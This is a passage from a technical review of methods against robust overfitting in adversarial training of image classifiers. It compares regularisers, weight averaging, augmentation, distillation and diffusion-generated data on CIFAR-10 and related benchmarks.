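Ghiasi and colleagues proposed a form of weight decay that changes at every step. Ordinary weight decay pulls on the weights with a force of λ‖w‖, while the loss pulls with a force equal to the size of its gradient, ‖∇L‖. Their method, adaptive weight decay, holds the ratio of the two at a chosen constant ρ by setting

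λₜ = ρ · ‖∇L(wₜ)‖ / ‖wₜ‖

Adaptive weight decay computes one penalty coefficient for the whole network and smooths it slightly between steps. The coefficient is larger when the gradient is large or the weights are small. For CIFAR-10 the best ρ was 0.022, which kept the penalty's gradient at about 2% of the size of the loss gradient.

The table compares this with the best fixed λ. Robust accuracy is the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The training loss reported in the paper includes the fixed penalty, but the last two columns exclude it.

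| Dataset | Robust accuracy, fixed | Robust accuracy, adaptive | Length of weights, fixed | Length of weights, adaptive | Training loss, fixed | Training loss, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2 | 50.0 | 35.6 | 7.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.5 | 27.2 | 51.3 | 13.4 | 0.01 | 1.47 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.7 | 19.7 | 25.6 | 15.0 | 2.87 | 2.56 |

Clean accuracy rose as well, from 84.3% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10, so the method did not gain robustness by giving up ordinary accuracy.

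These are the best scores, taken from early-stopped checkpoints, so they do not show how much robustness remained at the end of training. The evidence about the end of training comes from 200-epoch learning curves, where the adaptive version avoided the late decline on held-out CIFAR-10 images. Ghiasi and colleagues measured those curves with a three-step PGD attack, which gives weaker evidence of stability than AutoAttack would.

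The comparison with a fixed penalty may also overstate the benefit of adaptive weight decay. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the fixed-penalty checkpoints had almost no training loss, which suggests that early stopping picked them late in the run, after much of the overfitting had occurred. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues described earlier, plain adversarial training with the same size of Wide ResNet reached 50.8% under AutoAttack, slightly above the adaptive result. Other settings differed, including the 10% of training images that Ghiasi and colleagues held out, but the gain of almost five points over ordinary weight decay would probably be smaller against a well-tuned baseline.

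Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the benefit of adaptive decay to a better balance between fitting the data and keeping the weights small. The derivation for a normalised layer suggests another explanation. With adaptive decay, w stops changing length when it turns by about 2ρ radians per step, whatever the learning rate. For ρ = 0.022, that is 2.5° without momentum. As the schedule lowers the learning rate, the weights shrink until the layer turns as fast as before. The much shorter weights in the table fit this prediction. But a high effective rate can't be the only benefit, because networks held at a high learning rate never make the jump in robust accuracy that follows a learning-rate cut.

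### What the failures rule out

These experiments refute the simplest version of the claim, that any standard penalty or augmentation is enough once its strength is tuned. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the settings that preserved accuracy did not prevent robust overfitting, and the penalties that prevented it produced worse classifiers than early stopping.

These results do not refute the theory of strongly convex losses, because the networks never met its conditions. They also do not rule out other kinds of regularisation, because Rice and colleagues tested each remedy separately, mostly on one small network, and none of the penalties acted directly on how sharply the network's output changes around an image or on how confident its training targets were. Mixup does soften the targets, and of the remedies that used no extra data, it came closest to stopping the decline.

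## Which regularisers have kept long training stable?

Several later methods limit how sharply the loss rises when the weights or the image change slightly, how confident the training targets are, or both. On CIFAR-10, the best of them keep robust accuracy almost level to the end of a 200-epoch run, and above the peak of plain adversarial training.

### Attacking the weights

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, gave adversarial training a second attacker. The first changes each image separately, as before. The second makes a small change v to the network's weights θ, chosen to raise the loss on the whole batch. Training then minimises

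max_v (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_{θ+v}(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖ in every layer l

The constant γ limits the change in each layer to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights. An absolute limit would mean little, because multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged. Each training step has four parts:

1. Attack the images with ten-step PGD.
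2. Move the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images, within the limit set by γ.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the moved weights.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

Suppose a network has one weight and its loss has two valleys. The narrow valley has curvature 100 and a minimum loss of 0, and the wide one has curvature 1 and a minimum loss of 0.1. Plain training does best in the narrow valley. If an attacker can move the weight by 0.1, the loss at the bottom of each valley rises by half the curvature times 0.1². The loss is then 0.5 in the narrow valley and 0.105 in the wide one, so the wide valley is better.

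On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method raised peak accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 55.4% and added about 8% to the training time. It worked well with γ between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.02 the loss was flatter still and the generalisation gap smaller, but accuracy fell on both training and test images, which is the beginning of run C. Changing the weights at random instead had almost no effect up to γ = 0.3, and from 0.6 it made the network so hard to train that test accuracy fell.

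The results on SVHN were less stable. Weight perturbation raised final robust accuracy from 44.5% to 55.9%, but that was still 3.3 points below the peak. Under an ℓ2 attack, the gap between best and final accuracy grew from 1.8 points to 4.8, although the final network was more robust than without weight perturbation. Stutz and colleagues write that weight perturbation still needs early stopping, but in their CIFAR-10 curves it avoided the late rise in robust loss. The SVHN figures suggest that the need for early stopping depends on the dataset.

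It is also unclear whether adversarial weight perturbation works because it flattens the loss. When Stutz and colleagues plotted the loss around a network trained this way, it looked flat in random directions but particularly sharp in adversarial ones, which are the directions the method is meant to flatten. Wu, Xia and Wang justify the method with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee for networks with random noise added to their weights. One term in the bound depends on how large the weights are relative to the noise. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights and 50,000 training images, that term exceeds 40 even if the noise is as large as the weights. Since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound is uninformative for a network of this size.

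### Smoothing the loss around each image

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, looked at the loss as a function of the image instead. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the image. Adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the slope and curvature of the loss around each image. The attack sets the strength of this penalty, since training does not penalise a steep direction that the attack misses.

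Li and Spratling measured how much the training attack raised the loss, as a share of the increase from a 50-step attack. As training went on, the loss became more curved and that share shrank. The penalty built into adversarial training weakened, the gradients grew, and overfitting got worse. Their remedy is an explicit penalty on the difference between the network's raw class scores for each clean image and its attacked version, which they report reduced robust overfitting significantly. TRADES contains a similar term and still declines in long runs, so the form and weight of the penalty must matter.

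### Averaging the weights

The usual form of weight averaging updates a second copy of the weights, φ, after every training step:

φ ← τφ + (1 − τ)θ

Training continues on θ and does not use the averaged copy. With the common setting τ = 0.999 and 391 steps per epoch, weights from one epoch ago keep 68% of their original influence on the average, and weights from ten epochs ago keep 2%. Overfitting lasts for about a hundred epochs, so the average soon consists almost entirely of overfitted weights.

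The benefit therefore depends on how robust the networks being averaged are. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) varied τ for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. With standard augmentation, which pads each image and crops it at random, robustness was highest at τ = 0.9925, a memory of only about 130 steps, because a longer memory included too many deteriorated networks. With an augmentation that prevented the decline, a longer memory always helped.

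### Stronger augmentation

CutMix was the augmentation that worked best. It pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and, in its usual form, mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. If a patch from a cat photo covers 30% of a dog photo, the label becomes 70% dog and 30% cat.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained with TRADES for 400 epochs. Without weight averaging, CutMix kept robust accuracy steady after the learning rate was cut, but did not raise it above the peak reached with padding and cropping. This explains why earlier studies found augmentation no better than early stopping. When CutMix was combined with weight averaging, robust accuracy rose throughout the run. The best checkpoint reached 57.5% under a mixture of strong attacks, compared with 54.4% for weight averaging with padding and cropping.

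They attribute the gain to differences among the averaged networks. Three snapshots of one CutMix run had about the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Averaging the predictions of such networks would cancel some of these errors, and averaging their weights has nearly the same effect if the network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights.

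Mixup gained only 0.9 points over the same baseline, and it did best when the blended images stayed close to the originals. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Rebuffi and colleagues think robust networks need fine detail, which blending disturbs across the whole image but a patch leaves intact around it. On SVHN, CutMix added just 0.5 points. Those photographs often contain several digits, so pasting parts of them together suits the task poorly.

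Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, showed that augmentation can also help without averaging. They distinguish its hardness (how difficult the altered images are to learn) from its diversity (how many distinct alterations it produces). Greater diversity tends to improve both clean and robust accuracy. Greater hardness improves robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and past a certain limit it lowers both. Their scheme, IDBH, combines random erasing, changes to colour and shape, and a more varied form of cropping.

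*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports that, with IDBH alone, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.7% at the best checkpoint to 50.0% at the last. Final accuracy was 51.5% when IDBH was combined with the paper's own training recipe, and 52.3% when weight averaging was added as well. In both of these combined runs, the best and final figures are identical for AutoAttack and clean accuracy, so the last checkpoint was evidently the best. Accuracy therefore did not decline before the end of these runs, but it could still have fallen with longer training.

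How hard the augmented images should be depends on the network. *AROID* (2023) warns that images too hard for a network to fit will reduce its accuracy and even its robustness, although they also reduce robust overfitting. It uses a second network that learns during training which augmentation to apply to each image.

### Learning from a teacher

Soft labels restrain confidence more directly. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first train two teachers with the same design as the final network, one adversarially and one in the ordinary way. The final network's loss then has one term for predicting the correct label on attacked images and one for matching each teacher's probabilities. The method, often called learned smoothing, also averages the network's weights late in training.

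*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) does not use the separate teachers. It mixes the averaged network's own predictions with the original labels, which lowers the target confidence most on images where those predictions have low confidence.

Adversarial distillation usually relies on a teacher network that someone else has already trained, often one much larger than the student, the network being taught. Whether the method prevents robust overfitting in the student depends heavily on the teacher. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compares two robust teachers across five versions of the method on CIFAR-10. One teacher gave very confident predictions on the difficult training images that networks of the student's type consistently fail to learn, while the other gave uncertain ones.

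| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on difficult images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's best–final gap, average | 7.23 | 0.53 |
| Student's best–final gap, range | 5.06–8.04 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Student's final robust accuracy under AutoAttack, average | 40.68 | 50.59 |
| Student's final clean accuracy, average | 84.33 | 85.10 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With ten labels, an entropy of 0.059 corresponds to about 99.3% on one label, and 1.882 to about 45% on one label with the rest spread evenly. The maximum is 2.303, when all ten labels are equally likely. The choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice of distillation method.

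Two teachers can differ in more than their confidence, so the paper also varied the training images, replacing up to 20% of the learnable images in subsets of CIFAR-10 with difficult ones. The decline grew with the share of difficult images under plain adversarial training and under a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher, the student stayed stable even at 20% and never fitted all of its training images.

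Across a wide set of publicly available models, the teacher's robust accuracy correlated negatively with the student's, so the paper recommends choosing a teacher by a different test. The first step is to train one network adversarially, take the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, and collect the training images it gets wrong under attack. The second is to measure each candidate teacher's average entropy on those images. Higher entropy predicted a more robust student. This test can be run before the student's training begins, which is rare for a measure of adequate regularisation.

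The accompanying theory covers only a finite number of training steps. In the paper's two-layer model, an uncertain teacher keeps the student from memorising noise throughout those steps, whereas a student with a confident teacher starts to memorise it before they end.

### ReBAT

Wang and colleagues designed ReBAT to restore the balance in their trainer–attacker account. It uses the averaged network φ as a teacher while training is under way. On an attacked image x′ with label y, the loss is

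CE(f_θ(x′), y) + λ · KL(f_θ(x′) ‖ f_φ(x′))

The first term is the usual one. The second penalises disagreement with the averaged network, which changes slowly and has a flatter loss. A better θ in turn improves the average. The method also cuts the learning rate less. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the rate starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of 1.5 instead of 10 at epochs 100 and 150, so it ends at about 0.044 instead of 0.001.

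The table separates the two parts. Each cell gives the best and then the final robust accuracy of the averaged network under AutoAttack.

| Learning rate divided by | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50.80 / 50.75 | 50.74 / 50.65 | 50.31 / 50.30 |
| 1.5 | 50.81 / 50.58 | 51.13 / 51.22 | 50.52 / 50.50 |
| 4 | 50.38 / 46.95 | 50.87 / 47.88 | 51.00 / 49.02 |

Most of ReBAT's stability comes from keeping the learning rate from getting low. With averaging and the standard learning-rate decay factor of 10, final accuracy was 43.83%. Reducing the factor to 1.5 raised it to 50.58%, and the agreement term added only another 0.64 points.

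Weight averaging helps make up for the accuracy gain missed by not cutting the learning rate further because, like a larger cut, it reduces fluctuations in the weights.

The agreement term matters more when the learning rate gets low. On a cosine schedule that ended at 0.001, averaging alone finished at 44.1%, while ReBAT's loss finished at 49.8%, slightly below its peak of 51.0%.

### The methods side by side

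Wang and colleagues also tested the main alternatives under the same conditions, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255. They measured best and final robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Method | Best | Final | Best–final gap | Final clean accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.51 | 42.31 | 5.20 | 84.67 | 132 |
| Weight averaging | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 | 84.94 | 132 |
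| Learned smoothing | 49.82 | 49.37 | 0.45 | 84.48 | 290 |
| Weight perturbation | 50.09 | 49.85 | 0.24 | 80.62 | 143 |
| Weight averaging with CutMix | 49.67 | 49.59 | 0.08 | 80.30 | 169 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 | −0.09 | 81.91 | 136 |
| ReBAT with CutMix | 50.18 | 50.22 | −0.04 | 78.95 | 173 |

Weight averaging alone raises the peak but does nothing to prevent the decline. The last five methods almost eliminate the decline, and all of them finish above the best checkpoint of plain training. Their stability, unlike run C's, is therefore not just a result of having learned very little.

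ReBAT's final accuracy can exceed its "best" because the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy under 20-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images, then tested it with AutoAttack on the 10,000 test images. A different attack and a different set of images can easily rank two similar checkpoints differently. Under PGD on the test images, ReBAT's accuracy fell slightly, from 56.36% at the best checkpoint to 56.12% at the final one. The rise of 0.09 points under AutoAttack amounts to nine images, so the two checkpoints are best treated as equally robust.

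At the end of training, ReBAT's network classified about 65% of its training images correctly under attack, compared with over 80% for plain training. Wu, Xia and Wang report about 60% for an early-stopped network. ReBAT and early stopping thus limit how closely the network fits its training images, but ReBAT's network is more robust on new images.

The comparison is not fully independent, since Wang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and one of them also co-wrote the weight perturbation paper. ReBAT also remained stable on other networks. On VGG-16, an older convolutional design, plain training fell from 44.2% to 39.7%, while ReBAT went from 47.2% to 47.1%.

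### Longer runs and larger networks

A 200-epoch run might end before robust accuracy starts to fall, so Wang and colleagues extended two of the ResNet-18 runs to 500 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.22% to 51.32% for ReBAT with CutMix and barely changed for weight averaging with CutMix, from 49.59% to 49.70%. Robust accuracy did not decline in either run, or in the 1,000-epoch distillation run described earlier.

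This is good evidence that long training can be harmless, but weaker evidence that it is worthwhile. After 200 epochs, ReBAT without CutMix had already reached 51.22%, and its clean accuracy was three points higher than that of ReBAT with CutMix. The additional 300 epochs mostly made up for the slower learning that CutMix had caused.

A ResNet-18 is also fairly small, which makes it easier to keep stable. On a much larger Wide ResNet, weight averaging with CutMix lost 1.5 points over 200 epochs, falling from 55.11% to 53.60%, while ReBAT with CutMix barely changed, going from 55.75% to 55.72%. The effect of size is even clearer with TRADES, which lost 1.7 points on the ResNet-18 and 7.1 on the Wide ResNet. A larger network can memorise more, so regularisation that is adequate for a small network may be too weak for a large one.

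Learned smoothing and weight perturbation also stayed stable on the Wide ResNet, ending within 0.1 points of their best checkpoints. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet, using CutMix with weight averaging, and it kept improving for 400 epochs. The same combination can therefore be enough in one training set-up and not quite enough in another.

### What the regularisation costs

ReBAT's clean accuracy of 81.9% is nearly three points below that of plain training at the end of its run, but about the same as that of plain training stopped at its best checkpoint (81.6%). The second comparison is fairer because nobody would choose the overfitted network from the end of the run.

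Stronger training attacks add little robust accuracy and reduce clean accuracy by much more. A variant called ReBAT++ raises the training budget from 8/255 to 10/255 after the first learning-rate cut and uses a slightly larger cut. Final robust accuracy rose by 0.17 points, while clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.9%. On the Wide ResNet, robust accuracy rose by 0.11 points and clean accuracy fell by almost four.

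Adding an ordinary, non-robust teacher to ReBAT instead raises clean accuracy. In one run, clean accuracy rose to 84.2% and robust accuracy ended at 50.7%. This run nearly matched the clean accuracy of learned smoothing, had higher robust accuracy, and needed one trained teacher instead of two.

Strong augmentation helps small networks less than large ones. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments with weight averaging, CutMix lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 83.1% to 80.6% but raised that of a Wide ResNet from 84.3% to 86.1%. Robust accuracy improved for both, by 1.8 and 3.1 points respectively. A small network trained with CutMix underfits in a short run, and only longer training can recover some of the lost accuracy.

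The extra computation per epoch ranges from about 3% for ReBAT to 120% for learned smoothing, mostly for training the teachers. Early stopping also saves time by skipping the later epochs. Plain training peaked at around epoch 110, after about four hours on the researchers' hardware, while 200 epochs of ReBAT take about seven and a half. With that additional time, ReBAT gains 3.7 points of robust accuracy over the early-stopped network.

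Tuning may be the biggest drawback. Across the datasets and networks Wang and colleagues tried, the factor for the learning rate ranged from 1.3 to 6 and λ from 0.5 to 10. They advise using a stronger agreement term when the learning rate is cut more. This narrows the search but does not give the right values for a new dataset.

### How to check a long run

The basic check is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images throughout training. If the averaged network will make the predictions, the attacks should be run on it rather than on the latest weights, because the two accuracy curves can differ greatly.

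A weak attack is enough for this routine monitoring only if a strong attack confirms the result. Otherwise, the curve could hide a collapse such as catastrophic overfitting. AutoAttack is too slow to run at every epoch, but running it on the chosen checkpoint, the last checkpoint and a few in between will show whether a flat PGD curve reflects real robustness.

Small differences in accuracy between checkpoints mean little. Three of the CutMix snapshots each make 888 errors that the others don't, so any two of them disagree on at least 1,776 of the 10,000 test images. The difference in their accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 0.4 points from chance alone, and a decline of half a point could easily be noise. Repeating the whole run from a different random start would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

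The final network should also be at least as robust as an early-stopped one trained without the new regulariser. Checking only for stability would miss excessive regularisation, such as weight perturbation at γ = 0.02. If accuracy is low on the training images too, the regularisation is probably too strong for the network or the run too short. Training for another hundred epochs helps to tell which, because only an undertrained network will keep improving.

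## Does more training data do the same work as regularisation?

The methods in the previous section keep a network from fitting a fixed set of images too closely. The alternative is to train on more images, which on CIFAR-10 has raised robust accuracy far more than any regulariser has. It has also allowed much longer training runs.

### How much data does robustness need?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many training examples a classifier needs for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy. In their main model, each example has d features, and the two classes are clouds of points centred on θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. The noise in each feature can have a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough to build a linear classifier with a clean error of at most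 1%. Against an ℓ∞ attack with a moderate budget ε, the number of examples that suffices is a constant times

ε²√d

so doubling the budget quadruples the requirement.

No learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has an average robust error close to 50%, about the same as guessing. A few noisy examples give only a weak estimate of θ, spread over all the features. If no component of that estimate is larger than ε, an attacker can subtract the whole estimate from a new example, and what remains favours neither class. Regularisation can't help, because the data don't contain enough information about θ.

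The number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second data model, where every feature is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each attacked feature back to +1 or −1 needs only one example. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) covers later work in which the extra data needed for robustness also varied with the distribution.

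Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images counting the extra ones, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images, and they suggested that the dataset might be too small. Their theorem doesn't involve training time, so it explains a low ceiling on robust accuracy better than a decline during training.

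### Where the extra images come from

Unlabelled photographs are one source of extra training data. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to guess labels for such images, then trained adversarially on the images with these pseudo-labels. Rice and colleagues used the same idea in their run with pseudo-labelled images, described earlier.

By 2021 researchers were generating extra training images with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through a series of small steps. Rebuffi and colleagues added a million generated images to CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy stayed stable after the learning rate fell. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million and reached 63.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a Wide ResNet-28-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used a newer diffusion model, EDM, and matched that accuracy with one million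 images.

Their diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images, so its output can't contain information about the classes that the 50,000 originals lack. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to any procedure that starts from the same examples, including one that trains a diffusion model first. The large gains from generated images therefore show that the originals held enough information to train a much more robust classifier. Generated data used this way is closer to an elaborate form of augmentation than to a larger dataset.

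Generated images can improve robust accuracy more when the model that produces them was trained on additional data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the baseline without generated images had a robust accuracy of 21.6%. Adding images from a diffusion model trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised this to 23.4%. Adding images from a model trained on the full ImageNet, of which Tiny ImageNet is a subset, raised it to 31.3%, although the proportion of generated images in training also differed.

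### Long runs with 20 million generated images

Wang and colleagues tested long training on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet-28-10, the TRADES loss and ε = 8/255. Each row below is a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
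| None | 400 | 54.57 | 44.89 | 82.18 |
| None | 800 | 53.13 | 44.58 | 82.15 |
| 20 million | 400 | 63.69 | 63.84 | 91.45 |
| 20 million | 800 | 65.66 | 65.63 | 92.14 |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 66.31 | 66.60 | 92.32 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 67.14 | 67.10 | 92.61 |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 67.22 | 67.17 | 92.55 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 | 67.30 | 92.54 |

The 400-epoch run without generated images lost 9.7 points. No run with generated images lost more than 0.05 points, and longer runs ended higher, though the gains became small after 1,600 epochs.

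Every run appears to have used the same regularisation. The paper lists weight decay of 0.0005, weight averaging and label smoothing of 0.1 as general settings, with no separate recipe for the runs without generated images. So regularisation that was inadequate for 50,000 images was enough for 20 million. Similarly, the best ridge penalty in least squares shrinks as the number of examples grows.

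These runs last many epochs but don't take unusually many update steps. With batches of 2,048 images, an epoch takes about 25 steps, so 2,400 epochs take about 60,000. Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch runs, with batches of 128, took about 78,000. The run that lost 9.7 points took only 10,000 steps, so the number of steps can't explain why it declined and the longer runs did not.

### Long training or fresh data?

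With 10,000 original and 40,000 generated images per epoch, as described earlier, the 2,400-epoch run uses each original image

2,400 × 10,000 / 50,000 = 480 times

and each generated image

2,400 × 40,000 / 20,000,000 = 4.8 times

on average. The 400-epoch run without generated images used each original 400 times and declined badly. Repeating the originals 480 times did no visible harm when four-fifths of every epoch was nearly fresh.

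A second set of runs varied the number of generated images and kept training at 400 epochs. These runs used batches of 512, and original images made up 30% of each epoch, so the baseline differs slightly from the one above.

| Generated images | Uses per original | Uses per generated image | Best epoch | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | – | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.1 |
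| 50,000 | 120 | 280 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 120 | 140 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.4 |
| 200,000 | 120 | 70 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.8 |
| 500,000 | 120 | 28 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 0.0 |
| 1 million | 120 | 14 | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.2 |
| 50 million | 120 | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.0 |

The decline disappeared with 500,000 generated images, even though the run used each one 28 times. A network can therefore train on a fair amount of repetition without declining, and 20 million images are far more than it needs to stay stable for 400 epochs.

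In all six runs, robust accuracy began to decline after roughly 70 to 90 uses of the average image, counting originals and generated images together. This suggests how much repetition is too much. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked after 91 uses of each image. With 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 generated images, it peaked after 86, 91 and 73 uses of the average image. The two long runs without generated images peaked after 86 and 88 uses, although the learning rate fell only half as fast in the 800-epoch run.

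If that pattern holds, extra data delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. The run with 500,000 generated images stopped at 36 uses per generated image, and reaching 90 would have taken about 1,000 epochs. With 20 million images, it would take about 36,000 epochs, 15 times as long as the longest run. The evidence is thin, because each setting was run only once and the best epoch was picked using only 1,024 held-out images. The run with 200,000 generated images also peaked near the end of its schedule. A much longer run on half a million images would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

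The timing also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a low learning rate triggers the decline. If the rate followed a cosine curve down from 0.2, it was still about 0.18 or 0.19 when the two long runs without generated images peaked. Batch size may explain the discrepancy. Larger batches average out more gradient noise, and under the usual rule of scaling the learning rate in proportion to batch size, 0.18 at a batch size of 2,048 corresponds to about 0.011 at 128.

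The runs with 20 million images are thus a good test of training on a large amount of data, but they only weakly test long training on the same data. The 500-epoch run of ReBAT with CutMix, which did not decline, is a better test of repetition. It used each original image 500 times and no generated images, although CutMix altered the images each time.

### Does extra data make regularisers redundant?

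Generated images affect training much as a regulariser does. As Wang and colleagues added more of them, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images. Unlike a strong penalty, the generated images also raised clean accuracy, from 84.6% at the best checkpoint without them to 91.1% with a million of them.

Some regularisers stop helping once there is enough data. With a million generated images, ordinary padding, cropping and flipping gave 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. CutMix gave 62.81% and IDBH 63.24%, although both help considerably on the original dataset. Label smoothing still helped slightly, raising accuracy from 62.83% without it to 63.35% at a setting of 0.1. Wang and colleagues did not report runs without weight averaging or weight decay, so their results don't show that data alone is enough.

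Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compared newer training methods with and without generated images. Their method, DRA, adds a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model. Another method in the comparison, IKL, modifies the Kullback–Leibler term in the loss.

| Added method | Gain without generated images | Gain with 20 million |
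|---|---|---|
| DRA | 2.44 | 0.55 |
| IKL | 1.88 | 0.44 |

Both gains in robust accuracy shrink by about three-quarters, which suggests that the methods and the extra data have partly the same effect. The Wide ResNets in the two columns differ in depth, so the comparison is not exact. On a vision transformer with 20 million generated images, DRA still added 1.27 points. The overlap therefore depends on the network, and a larger or more flexible one may benefit more from a regulariser.

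### The most robust networks

Larger networks, more generated images and longer training have since raised the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. All figures below are for ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack.

| Year | Network | Generated images | Epochs | Uses per original | Uses per generated image | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 400 | 1.6 | 70.69 | 93.25 |
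| 2024 | Wide ResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 10,000 | 1,250 | 1.5 | 73.71 | 93.68 |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 74.97 | 95.76 |

The first network is Wang and colleagues' largest. The second comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who kept the same weight decay, weight averaging and label smoothing. They also trained a network only on generated images, using each once, and it reached 71.7%, so a network can become very robust without repeating any training images.

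The third is a large vision transformer from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. It was trained with weight averaging and stronger label smoothing, at 0.4. The product of weight decay and learning rate sets how much the weights shrink at each step. Here the weight decay was 0.5, a thousand times the usual value, but the learning rate was only 0.0001, so the product was the same as for a weight decay of 0.0005 at a learning rate of 0.1.

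This run is long, with about 490,000 update steps. Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping and tested only the last checkpoint. Robust accuracy rose from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.97% after 10,000 (one of the paper's tables has 74.94%), though final scores can't rule out a slightly higher peak earlier in a run. Even with 10,000 epochs, training used the average image only about ten times, well below the 70 to 90 uses at which models began to overfit on the smaller datasets.

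*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the RobustBench leaderboard lists for this budget, all published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust, at 75.28%, is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an extra processing step. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added this step to the finished network, replacing every internal signal close to its usual average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, and it raised the score by 1.57 points without further training.

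### Limits of image quality and computing power

More generated images help only if they are good enough. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on images of varying quality, using almost every image only once, and fitted formulas for the robust loss. For perfect images, one of them is

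loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Halving the middle term takes about 20 times as many images.

Another of their formulas accounts for image quality. According to its fitted values, going from five million generated images to an unlimited number would lower the loss by less than 0.01 for the worst images (FID 35.5) and by about 0.17 for the best (FID 1.65). Since these runs hardly repeated any images, the early plateau with poor images can't come from memorising individual ones. The network is more likely learning quirks of the generated images that real photographs don't share. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found a similar plateau for networks with provable robustness, where the benefit of more generated data eventually diminished unless the network also grew.

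FID only partly predicts which generated images will help. In Wang and colleagues' tests, images generated for a chosen class had an FID of 2.48 and gave a robust accuracy of 62.8%. Images generated without a class and labelled afterwards had a better FID, 1.96, but gave 62.5%, possibly because their labels were less reliable. A million images with a much worse FID, 35.5, still gave 57.8%, above the 54.4% peak without generated images. Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality is not the main reason generated data works, and cite earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

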